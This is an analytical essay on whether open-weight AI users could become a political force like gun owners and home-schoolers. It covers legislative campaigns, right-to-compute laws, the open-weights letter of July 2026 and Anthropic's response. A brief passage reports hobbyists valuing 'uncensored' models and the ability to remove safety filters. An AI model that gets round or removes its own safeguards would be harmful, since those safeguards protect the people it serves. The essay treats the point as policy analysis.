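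Michael Farris, president of the Home School Legal Defense Association (HSLDA), explained why the bill might apply to home-schoolers in an alert dated 15 February. The bill defined a school as a "nonprofit day or residential school", which could describe a family home. Parents in most states had to report something to their school district, so an official might decide that the district had jurisdiction over them. A parent would then need a teaching certificate, and would need one in every subject to teach older children. Farris (1994), in *Congress Will Require Home Schoolers To Be Certified Teachers*, estimated that this would amount to a ban for more than 99% of home-schoolers. Democrats on the committee had also rejected an exemption proposed by Dick Armey, a Texas Republican.

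The alert's headline made a stronger claim than its text. Farris wrote that the clause "may be interpreted" this way. He added that if it passed, his side would argue that it covered only public schools. Committee staff had told him that the Democrats rejected Armey's exemption because of private schools, not home schools, and Miller denied intending to regulate home-schoolers. The danger was therefore doubtful, but any parent could see from the headline that they might lose the ability to home-school altogether.

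HSLDA contacted 150 state and regional home-school organisations, according to Christianity Today's *Home Schooling* (1994). These groups reached an estimated 900,000 parents through telephone trees, in which each person called several others. The parents were told to ask for a vote against the bill and for Armey's amendment. Christian broadcasters and talk radio also spread the news. Southeast Missourian's *Even after changes federal education bill still flawed* reports that Rush Limbaugh, then the best-known conservative radio host, covered it.

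Estimates of the number of calls vary widely. The Missouri paper reported tens of thousands, while Christianity Today reported between 500,000 and a million in eight days. Half a million would be about 1,150 calls per House office. Pitsch and Schnaiberg (1994) reported in *Federal File* that a single office received up to 80 calls an hour and that callers virtually shut down several offices at times. Home-schoolers also took all 1,500 copies of the 1,000-page bill from the House document room.

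Congress gave way before the debate began. In a recorded message for callers, Miller's office regretted "any misunderstanding" and offered to support changes. On 23 February Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, promised in a press release to vote to amend the bill, and leaders of both parties agreed to do so, according to *Phone Campaign Gains Education Bill Change* (1994), an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times. The next day the House voted 424 to 1 to remove the clause, with Miller opposed. It then voted 374 to 53 to adopt an exemption for home schools, although every Democrat on the committee had opposed Armey's earlier one.

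These margins reflect how little opposition the exemption faced as well as how much the callers cared. Hardly anyone was campaigning to make home-schooling parents get teaching certificates, so Democrats could exempt them without giving up anything they wanted from the bill. The home-schoolers had also asked for the bill's defeat, but it became law that October. Even now HSLDA claims only a little over 90,000 member families, or about 200 per congressional district, which is too few to decide most elections. A group that small can win an exemption when its opponents don't mind granting it. That could happen with an AI bill that covered hobbyists by accident, but not with one written to stop the release of the most capable weights, since exempting those weights would defeat its purpose.

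### Illinois in 2025

States regulate home-schooling more than Congress does, and HSLDA has used the same method on state legislators for decades. In 2009 a man named Cook tried to negotiate a compromise over an Arkansas bill. He told ProPublica (*Small group goes to great lengths to block homeschooling regulation*) that "the only legislation they wanted was what Alaska had, which was nothing". Co-sponsors withdrew and the bill failed. HSLDA has won such fights even though only about 15% of home-schoolers were members, according to Education Week (2015).

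In February 2025 Terra Costa Howard, a Democrat in the Illinois House, introduced House Bill 2827 after journalists investigated the abuse and neglect of home-schooled children in the state. Illinois did not require parents to report that they were home-schooling. Her bill would have made them file a form, hold a high-school diploma and show officials their children's work on request. Parents who did not comply could have faced truancy charges.

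Illinois residents can register a position on a bill by filing a witness slip online. Most bills get about a dozen slips, and the most controversial get a few hundred. The Homeschool Act drew 40,536 in opposition, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois tried to regulate homeschooling. But the backlash was huge* (2025). Illinois Policy, which opposed the bill, reports between 42,000 and 52,000 slips against each of three versions in *‘Homeschool Act’ stalls on Illinois House floor after fierce opposition*. The same people could file against every version, so adding the three totals could count them more than once.

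Far fewer people travelled than filled in slips. HSLDA (2025) counted more than 2,000 parents and students at the state Capitol on 6 March, while The Daily Signal's *Despite Flood of Opposition, Homeschool Act Advances Out of Committee* (2025) reported hundreds at the 19 March hearing. If politicians judge how strongly people feel by what they sacrifice, as Hill argues, those trips were better evidence than the slips, which take minutes to fill in. HSLDA evidently valued personal contact, because it advised families to visit legislators in their districts and bring cookies.

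The committee approved the bill despite the slips, by 8 votes to 4, with one member voting present. Costa Howard then narrowed it so that an official could demand samples of a child's work only during a truancy investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 2827* (2025) records that the committee backed this version by 9 to 4 on 9 April, two days before the deadline for sending bills to the Senate. On deadline day Costa Howard announced that the bill wasn't ready, according to Bishop, a radio reporter. It went back to the Rules Committee without a vote of the full House and was still there a year later.

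Democrats held 78 of the 118 seats, so Republicans could not have stopped the bill alone. Costa Howard probably held it back because she wasn't sure of the 60 votes she needed, which would mean that at least 19 Democrats were doubtful. One Chicago Democrat, La Shawn Ford, had spoken at a rally against it. Afterwards HSLDA pointed members to a list of votes and asked them to send handwritten cards thanking legislators who had voted no or abstained. Costa Howard promised to keep negotiating, but Kathy Wentz of the Illinois Homeschool Association told Chalkbeat that there was "no version of this bill that we will not fight".

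### Connecticut, Nebraska and New Hampshire in 2026

A year later, home-schoolers in Connecticut put up a similar fight and lost. According to HSLDA (2026), the hearing on House Bill 5468 lasted nearly 19 hours and drew written testimony from more than 3,000 people. The House still passed the bill 96 to 53 in April, the Senate passed it 22 to 14 in May, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 26 May. Once it takes effect, every parent will have to state each year how their child will be educated. A parent who wants to withdraw a child from school to teach at home will first have to pass a check for child-abuse findings and open investigations.

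Democrats controlled both legislatures, so party control does not explain why Connecticut acted and Illinois did not. One difference was the death of an eleven-year-old girl, Jacqueline Torres-García. People in Connecticut learned in autumn 2025 that her body had been found, and supporters linked her case to the lack of oversight.

The sponsors also gave up the parts of the bill that would have hurt the most people. To win over hesitant Democrats, they dropped a requirement that parents show evidence of their teaching every year (CT Mirror, 2026). The abuse check applies only to new withdrawals, so families already home-schooling will only have to file the annual form. Even the House Republican leader said his members did not object to a check as such, and their own alternative included one.

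Home-schoolers gave most of the testimony, and very few other people took part. A sponsor, Jennifer Leeper, told CT Mirror that people elsewhere were shocked that such rules did not already exist. The bill passed without a wider public campaign because the sponsors' party had enough votes. Leeper called the abandoned teaching requirement too ambitious "for folks in year one", which gives home-schoolers some reason to see the law as a first step. A Republican senator urged them to vote the law's supporters out in November, and HSLDA has filed a federal lawsuit against it, according to Dentel (2026), in *Good legislation passes in 2026*.

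Nebraska's sponsors also succeeded by shortening their proposed restriction and applying it more broadly. Their first bill would have barred parents under investigation for abuse from moving a child to home-schooling until the inquiry ended, which could take 60 days. After that bill stalled, they cut the wait to at most 14 days, extended it to transfers to any kind of school, and put it into a larger education bill, which a Republican governor signed. HSLDA's *Homeschool freedom takes a hit after wave of bad legislation* calls this the first new restriction in decades. Similar bills failed in West Virginia when the session ended at midnight on 14 March.

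In New Hampshire, by contrast, Governor Kelly Ayotte signed a law in July that lets parents choose whether to notify the authorities and ends compulsory annual evaluations (Timmins, 2026, *Ayotte signs bill loosening homeschooling requirements*). Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers. Home-schoolers can therefore win looser rules, not only block stricter ones, where the party in power agrees with them.

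### The two groups compared

| Condition | Gun owners | Home-schoolers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About a third of adults, with great weight in rural states | Very small; too few to decide most elections |
| Unequal intensity | Strong in action, less clear in polls | Very strong; few opponents turn up |
| Single-issue voting | Some evidence from Senate votes | Much evidence of calls, little of changed votes |
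| Organisation | NRA, with clubs, a magazine and candidate grades | HSLDA, with state associations and alerts |
| Low salience for others | Yes, except after a massacre | Yes, except after a child's death |
| Veto points | Filibuster and Republican allies | Committees and doubtful members of the majority party |
| Favourable status quo | Yes under federal law | Yes in most states |

The greatest difference between the two groups is size. Gun owners are numerous enough to threaten a senator's re-election, while home-schoolers usually have to rely on being vocal, sympathetic and easy to satisfy. Home-schoolers are therefore the more encouraging precedent for a small constituency, but also the more limited one, because their greatest victory was over a clause that its own author hardly defended.

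Home-schooling and gun ownership are both part of people's ordinary lives. Home-schooling takes up most of a family's weekdays, and many gun owners hunt, shoot at a club or keep a weapon by the bed. When a law threatens either practice, the people affected can easily picture what they would lose. A parent might have to send her children back to a school she had rejected, and a gun owner might have to give up a gun.

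They were also organised before they had anything to fight. HSLDA could reach parents within days in 1994 because 150 associations already had their telephone numbers. The Illinois rally of 6 March 2025 took place on Cherry Pie Day, an annual event at which home-schoolers visit the Capitol, so the organisers only had to change the message. Both national organisations also offered members the kind of benefit Olson described. The NRA had its magazine, and HSLDA gave legal help to parents in trouble with the authorities. These benefits gave each organisation a list of people to tell how their legislators had voted.

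The laws that passed over the objections of gun owners and home-schoolers mostly spared the people best placed to resist. The 1994 ban let owners keep the guns they already had, the 2022 act applied its longer checks to buyers under 21, and Connecticut's abuse check will apply to parents who have not yet begun to home-school. Future buyers and future home-schoolers are hard to organise because many of them do not know that they will be affected. Sparing current practitioners makes a law easier to pass, but it isn't always enough. Manchin–Toomey would also have let owners keep every gun they had, and it failed in 2013, six votes short.

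## The case that open-model users will become a blocking constituency

Running an AI model at home is like shooting and home-schooling in that it takes equipment and skill, people do it week after week, and a law could end it. If the resemblance is close enough, users of open-weight models will fight such a law the way gun owners and home-schoolers have, and legislators will learn to leave them alone.

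### A practice that a law could take away

The case begins with the control people have over a model they have downloaded, which they can run even offline. This control is central to *Openness Made All of This Possible*, an essay the Open Source Initiative published in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models. The organisation, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wrote that American start-ups build on open models "precisely because they can control them". It warned that a ban would leave American developers "legally fenced out" of work that everyone else could use.

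Others describe this control as a right. Chinault, in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, told New Hampshire legislators that "lawful computation is not a privilege to be granted by the state". He represents the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, and he worries more that people will need permission to use AI than that it will become too powerful. Keith Ammon, a Republican in the state's House, said the right to compute is "like the freedom of the press or the Second Amendment", according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. He also said he didn't want three giant companies controlling AI.

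These claims about rights also support a prediction about politics. People usually fight harder to keep something than to get it. A rule against releasing weights would spread its benefits over the whole public but burden people who could say exactly what they had lost.

A rule on new releases would, however, let users keep the models they have already downloaded, just as the gun laws that passed mostly let owners keep their guns. But unlike an old rifle, an old model is soon far worse than the best one available. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Choksi and colleagues that users move to a new model as soon as it beats the last. The hobby therefore depends on new models, and stopping their release would hurt current users, who are easier to organise than future ones. A rule confined to frontier models would hurt current users more slowly.

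### What members of r/LocalLLaMA want

Lee and colleagues studied what these users care about by reading r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023, just after the first Llama leaked, to January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, chose 23 relevant ones, and took the most discussed posts from those, plus some posts that fitted no topic. One researcher then read the discussions under about 130 posts and labelled comments by theme.

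This method is good for finding the range of members' reasons, but it can't reliably measure how common each one is, because the busiest discussions are not typical and half of the people in the sample had commented only once.

Many members wanted a model that would not change without warning. One complained that updates to ChatGPT had repeatedly ruined work that depended on it. Others wanted privacy, including one who used a model with therapy patients and could not send the patients' conversations to an outside company. Running a model at home can also be cheap for people who already have the equipment. One member had processed eight billion tokens, or fragments of text, for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest online service would have charged $400.

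Some members simply wanted a model that would do what they asked. They found closed models' safety filters paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used "uncensored" versions for things like horror stories and erotic role-play. One reason these members used open-weight models was the ability to remove safeguards, which safety researchers list among the dangers of open weights.

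Members acknowledged that programs were hard to install and that closed models were better at most things. One calculated that a new Apple laptop would have to run non-stop for six years before it cost less than paying for OpenAI's model. Some therefore used both, keeping local models for sensitive work and asking ChatGPT about everything else. This weakens the comparison with home-schooling, because many users of open models already have a substitute they like, whereas a parent who loses the right to home-school has to send her child to a school.

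They also disagreed about what "open" means. One camp held that a model is open source only if its maker publishes the training data and code, so that others can rebuild it. A second camp thought open code for running the model was enough, since users could supply their own weights, which it compared to the icons in a computer program. Lee and colleagues call both camps purists and contrast them with pragmatists, who cared about what they could do with a release. The pragmatists argued that hardly anyone could afford to retrain Llama even with its data, so the weights were the valuable part and Meta deserved some gratitude for releasing them.

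This dispute could matter when a legislature writes an exemption. A bill that exempted only fully open models might satisfy the purists who want training data published, but it would leave out most of the models that members run.

The members quoted in the study were largely hostile to regulation. Some saw safety rules as a pretext for large companies to shut out competitors. They objected to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed, because it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. They also argued that criminals would do harm with or without open models, and that driving models off trusted sites such as Hugging Face would send people to riskier sources.

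Some members thought that publishing weights defeats regulation by itself, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once copies are in circulation. This belief is a problem for anyone who hopes to organise open-model users, since someone who expects to be able to download the model and ignore the law has little reason to write to a senator.

### Volunteers, companies and llama.cpp

Home users also depend on llama.cpp, a program that few people outside the hobby have heard of. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 to run Meta's first Llama model on an ordinary computer. It supports compressed weights. At four bits per weight, for example, a model with seven billion parameters fits in normal memory. Ollama and LM Studio, the easier programs that many hobbyists use, rely on llama.cpp.

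*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces who wrote each of the 7,681 changes that the project accepted in its first three years. A home user can't run downloaded weights until somebody writes code for that type of model, and the companies that make models seldom write it. Among 69 model families with at least five changes each, the typical owner had written none of its family's changes. The project's core team wrote 34% of the changes, and people with no known employer wrote another 30%. AI companies therefore rely largely on other people's work to reach home users.

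The volunteers depend on the companies in turn, both for models, which cost far too much for hobbyists to train, and increasingly for code. Individuals wrote about 65% of the accepted changes at the start but only about 30% by 2026. Hardware makers contribute because they want their chips to run models well. Nvidia went from almost no involvement to doing about half of the work on Vulkan, a system meant to serve graphics chips from every manufacturer. In February 2026 Gerganov and his core team became employees of Hugging Face, though the code is still free for anyone to use and alter.

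This dependence gives each side a reason to defend the other. It might also make Hugging Face an organiser for users. The company regularly deals with them on non-political matters, as the NRA did with gun owners through its clubs, and it could tell them when a bill threatened the models they download. But its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and it might accept a compromise that many hobbyists would hate, such as screening uploads.

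The study also found that Chinese companies account for 36 of the model designs that llama.cpp can run, twice as many as the largest American technology companies. So cutting off Chinese weights would hurt hobbyists more directly than a licensing rule for American frontier models.

### What right-to-compute laws do

Supporters of this view can point to Montana, which in April 2025 became the first state to enact a right-to-compute law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits state and local restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes. It defines these resources broadly enough to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. Restrictions that infringe the rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably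 necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

Lawyers call this standard strict scrutiny, and American courts normally reserve it for laws that burden fundamental rights. Most economic regulation faces a much easier test, which a law fails only if the challenger shows that legislators could have had no sensible reason for it. Suppose Montana required a licence to run any model above a certain size. Under the easier test, the state would only need to argue that large models might help hackers. Under the act, it would have to prove that the danger was serious and that no milder measure, such as punishing the hackers, would deal with it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pluribus News that innovators would be "innocent until proven guilty".

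The act lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy. An earlier version of the act would have required a means of shutting the AI down. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network that drafts bills for state legislators to copy, publishes a model law, the *Right to Compute Act*, that has almost the same wording but leaves out the critical infrastructure requirement.

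Montana's act protects less than its name suggests. It does not override federal law, so it could not stop Congress from requiring approval before a model's release. Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could repeal it or add exceptions. It protects owning and using a computational resource but does not mention publishing one, which is what a release rule would restrict. Ohio's bill, as introduced, was broader and covered "use, development, deployment, or possession", according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis.

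No other state had followed Montana by April 2026. In New Hampshire, Ammon first proposed a constitutional amendment, CACR 6, under which the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". A House committee opposed it 17 to 0, and the House rejected it in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *CACR 6*. An ordinary bill, HB 1124, got further. A committee backed it 15 to 0 and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March, but the Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). It did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

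An Ohio committee approved an amended version of House Bill 392 on 10 June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August. Legislators in South Dakota and South Carolina have considered similar measures, and an Idaho bill failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* and Chinault.

### The comparison with the Second Amendment

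CACR 6 used the Second Amendment's phrase "shall not be infringed", but gun owners have much stronger legal protection. Their right is in the federal constitution, so an ordinary majority can't remove it, and it binds Congress as well as the states. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the right belongs to individuals, and since 2022 it has required governments to show that gun restrictions fit the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Right-to-compute laws rest on general rights to property and expression, which their sponsors say extend to computers. Whether publishing weights is protected speech is a separate question.

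Gun owners have also won votes on this kind of wording. In 2022 about 65% of Iowa voters approved a state constitutional amendment that subjects gun restrictions to strict scrutiny, whereas New Hampshire's computing amendment never reached the voters.

A movement can claim a right before any court recognizes it. The NRA and its allies argued for an individual right to own guns long before the Supreme Court accepted one, and in the meantime the claim gave members a simple principle to apply to every new bill. "The right to compute" could serve the same purpose if enough people came to believe in it.

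### Who asked for these laws

So far, the people promoting these laws have mostly been legislators and policy groups. Montana's bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state. Its sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, had already passed a law protecting cryptocurrency miners. Ammon got the idea for his amendment from Steve Cobb, who worked for an AI start-up and was worried about SB 1047. Cobb had once moved to New Hampshire with the Free State Project, a plan for libertarians to settle there.

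The witnesses for Ohio's bill had similar backgrounds. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* lists them as its two sponsors, several think tanks, the state chamber of commerce and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group. Nobody testified on behalf of hobbyists or a developers' association.

New Hampshire provides the clearest measure of public support. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that tracks bills, lists 11 submissions in favour of the bill and 96 against. FastDemocracy's *HB 1124* shows that twelve New Hampshire residents sent the House committee written testimony against the bill and one sent testimony for it. The other three supporters who sent testimony were from Connecticut and Washington, DC. Illinois home-schoolers and their allies filed 40,536 slips against a single bill. Illinois has about nine times as many people as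 New Hampshire, which explains only a small part of the difference.

This is somewhat unfair to the hobbyists, because the home-schoolers were resisting a threat, while HB 1124 only offered protection against a future one. Few gun owners would travel to a hearing to support a right that nobody was attacking. Users of open models might still turn out if a state tried to ban those models, but the low turnout does mean that right-to-compute laws are not evidence of a mass movement. Sympathetic legislators were enough to pass Montana's law. Republicans controlled the governorship and both chambers, and the state Senate vote was unanimous.

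The laws may also serve other interests better than they serve hobbyists. Chinault wrote that HB 1124 would prevent bans based only on the scale of computing. But a compute threshold is one of the easiest ways to exempt hobbyists from a rule on frontier models. Removing such thresholds would therefore mainly benefit companies that train or run the largest models. Gizmodo reports a related criticism, that the laws could protect large companies from local regulation of AI projects. The bills also draw opposition over data centres from people who may not care about open models. The only opponent on Ohio's witness list was an environmental group, the Alliance for the Great Lakes.

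### A hobby or a politics

It is also unclear whether users of open models agree about politics beyond this issue. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the researcher applied the label for building tools 219 times, the one for regulation 85 times and the one for the role of democracy in AI development 13 times. Regulation is probably over-represented, since one of the chosen topics was the development of open-source AI. Forum members evidently spent much of their time there discussing how to make things work.

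Their complaints do not fit one party either. Resentment of "AI safety" rules would suit a libertarian Republican, but some members also accused AI companies of taking people's data without permission, a complaint that usually leads to demands for more regulation. Others distrusted companies that put profit first. Some members, such as one who wanted models that were better at Finnish, cannot vote in American elections.

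Having members in both parties could help open-model users, since they could matter to more politicians than a group loyal to one party. But the NRA got much of its power from its alliance with Republicans, and a mixed group would find such an alliance harder to form.

The best reply to the evidence of apathy is that gun owners were once unorganised too. The NRA took decades to turn them into a political force. Home-schoolers organised faster. HSLDA was founded in 1983, and by 1994 it could flood Congress with calls within days. Open-model users who now swap advice about graphics cards on forums might be at the same early stage.

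r/LocalLLaMA already has some of the habits that organising requires. When the creator of a model called WizardVicunaLM could not afford to train larger versions, other members donated their own computing power and trained them. They did this without a leader or any formal organisation, and they gave the results away. Olson's theory would lead one to expect less generosity, although the people who trained those models could also use them. Someone who telephones Congress gets nothing that those who stayed silent do not also get.

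The reply shows that a hobby can become a constituency, but most hobbies never do. Gun owners and home-schoolers also had organisations that knew who their members were and could reach them by post or telephone. Reddit users are mostly anonymous, so nobody can easily tell those in a particular district how their representative voted. The forum data end in January 2025, eighteen months before Washington considered cutting off Chinese models. Such a threat could give somebody a reason to start compiling a contact list of users.

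## The case that the force is companies, not citizens

Home users have done little so far to influence AI law, yet the Trump administration backed away from restricting Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Most of the people who had objected to restrictions spoke for companies. This suggests a second view, that open-weight politics is ordinary business lobbying in populist language, and that Wilson's account of concentrated interests explains it better than the history of gun rights does. A restriction would cost some companies a great deal and protect others from cheaper competitors. Wilson expected two organised groups to fight over such a policy while most of the public paid little attention.

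### The letter of 24 July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, alarmed Washington because it came close to the best American models. Senior officials discussed imposing sanctions, using a trade blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter against such measures.

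The 25 companies and organisations that first signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted the government to address unlawful copying through narrower legal measures. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models.

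The letter does not mention China, although Chinese models were the ones at risk. It describes benefits for factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms but not for someone running a model at home, and it makes no claim about a right to compute. It also omits the privacy of a person's conversations and the freedom to remove a model's filters, both of which members of r/LocalLLaMA care about.

The letter's first signatories included companies that sell hardware (Nvidia, Dell), publish models (Meta, Mistral) or build products on other people's models (Replit, Perplexity). Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also signed, as did the non-profits Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, and their absence quickly became the main focus of attention, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).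 OpenAI had signed by 25 July, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted it among 32 signatories, and Google signed that weekend. Amazon's cloud division followed on the Tuesday, though its chief executive said parts of the letter "need further definition over time", according to Capital Brief.

By 3 August Microsoft, which hosts the full list of signatories, counted more than 270 companies and organisations. A few represent enthusiasts more than customers, and the makers of Ollama and LM Studio also signed, but no individuals did. That week, employees of frontier AI companies signed a different petition under their own names, asking the government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 of them in *Open letters about AI development*.

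On 27 July Nvidia also launched a more permanent organisation, the Open Secure AI Alliance. It began with 37 companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and later grew to more than 230. The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as assets for cyber defence. Within two weeks of Kimi K3's announcement, the companies had a common text, a list of supporters and an organisation to continue the campaign. Home-schoolers organised about as quickly in 1994, but they did it by telephoning parents.

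### The start-ups and the software association

Two days before Huang's post, the Little Tech Association had sent letters to President Trump, the commerce secretary and the White House science adviser. The start-ups stated their demands more directly, asking for strong American open-weight models and for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies. "We're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic," he said in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

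The difference between the two letters could matter in a negotiation. If Washington restricted Chinese models but subsidised American ones, Nvidia and Meta could say they had won much of what they asked for, but the start-ups could not, at least until an American company published a model as good as Kimi.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, made a similar appeal to lawmakers on 2 December, stressing that open-weight models lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members include Microsoft and OpenAI (MLex, *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*), so it can hardly campaign against closed models and instead defends its customers' ability to choose.

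In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (August 2026), BSA asked for official guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, and for government purchasing rules that do not exclude products built on open models. The association also wanted the law to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". A company that used a model carelessly would answer for the harm, but the developer would not face special duties merely because it had published the weights. Under that principle, it would be hard to justify requiring approval before release.

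### What each kind of company gains

A company's position on open weights usually follows from how it makes money, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits when more organisations run their own. It also has a longer-term reason to support open models, according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers, but they want to depend on Nvidia less, partly by designing their own chips, and users of open models could eventually replace them as customers.

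Microsoft's cloud service sells access to closed models and hosts open ones, so the company profits from both. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away a model that other companies would have to sell. Investors gain when the start-ups they fund spend less on AI.

Companies that build on models want lower prices and more control. Replit, which sells an AI coding service, found Kimi K3 "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could also push down other suppliers' prices. DoorDash, a delivery company that signed the letter, plans to give routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models and keep sensitive work with an American provider, according to Fortune (2026). In the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, one founder reports cutting his personal AI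 bill from $800 a month to nothing. According to the same article, Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with a DeepSeek model to save money.

OpenAI's reason for signing is less obvious, because cheap open models compete with its main product. Forlini suggests that it was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. In June the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing its next model. A closed-model company may dislike Kimi and still not want the government to have the power to ban it.

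The non-profits are the main exception. The State of AI points out that Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have no commercial stake in the outcome, although many of the other signatories are paying members of the Linux Foundation. The Open Source Initiative, another non-profit, opposed restrictions but also emphasised the harm to business, warning that start-ups would have to pay prices set by "the very incumbents advocating for restrictions".

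None of these motives shows that the companies are wrong. A hospital may well be safer with a model it controls, even if Nvidia says so to sell chips. The motives are more useful for predicting which companies would keep paying for a long campaign and what offer might persuade them to stop.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic lobby against open weights?

The start-ups accused the leading closed-model companies of using national security to get rid of competitors. Several news organisations reported such lobbying in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that they were raising alarms about Chinese open models and wanted government reviews of frontier models to cover competitors such as Meta. The New York Times went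 further, reporting that they had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

OpenAI disputes part of this. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). A spokesperson said advances in those models were "not an argument against openness". But after OpenAI signed the letter, The Decoder reported that the company was said to still be lobbying against open weights.

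Official records cannot settle the matter, because American companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and on which subjects, but not what they ask for. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million between April and June 2026, mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Axios does not list open weights among either company's subjects, though a meeting about safety standards could easily have covered them. There is good evidence that both companies encouraged officials to worry about Chinese open models, but the evidence that they sought specific restrictions comes from anonymous sources. None of these reports shows either company asking for a general ban on open weights.

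Their opponents had more money. Meta, Google and Microsoft together spent about $12.25 million on lobbying in the same three months, nearly four times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of that went to unrelated subjects, such as Meta's work on child safety, so the figure is a better guide to what these companies could spend on open weights than to their actual spending on it.

After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration shifted its focus to making American models more competitive, the New York Times reported. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the paper that the dispute was a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power. This is the best evidence for the company view, because executives achieved in days what hobbyists had not attempted. But it is one case, and the companies may not have been the only cause. The president's AI adviser, David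 Sacks, already favoured open models, and a White House official denied that anyone had seriously discussed a blanket ban. Xi Jinping was also due to visit in September, and industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then.

### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that refused to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision on 27 July, writing that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

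Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it keeps secret. His second fear is that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

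He proposed three measures instead: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomed proposals to exempt the less capable models that start-ups and universities make. He also rejected the signatories' claim that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

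Masnick replied in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He regards distillation as a form of learning, not theft. He also thinks Anthropic is badly placed to complain about copying, because it had to pay authors a large settlement after downloading pirated books. Sacks called the testing proposal "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said that waiting for approval would handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune (2026).

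The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation helps China catch up. The argument about testing is more important. The same model could pass as a closed service and fail as an open release, so a strict pass mark could keep the most capable open models off the market without a ban. Amodei would presumably reply that such a model is more dangerous once its weights are public. He wrote that the question of whether open models are riskier should be settled by tests "rather than be decided in advance".

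Self-interest does not explain everything Anthropic has asked for. Axios reports that it endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, including tests of its own models, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. But a large company can benefit from an expensive rule if its smaller competitors find it harder to comply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies.

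### What if a company changed its mind?

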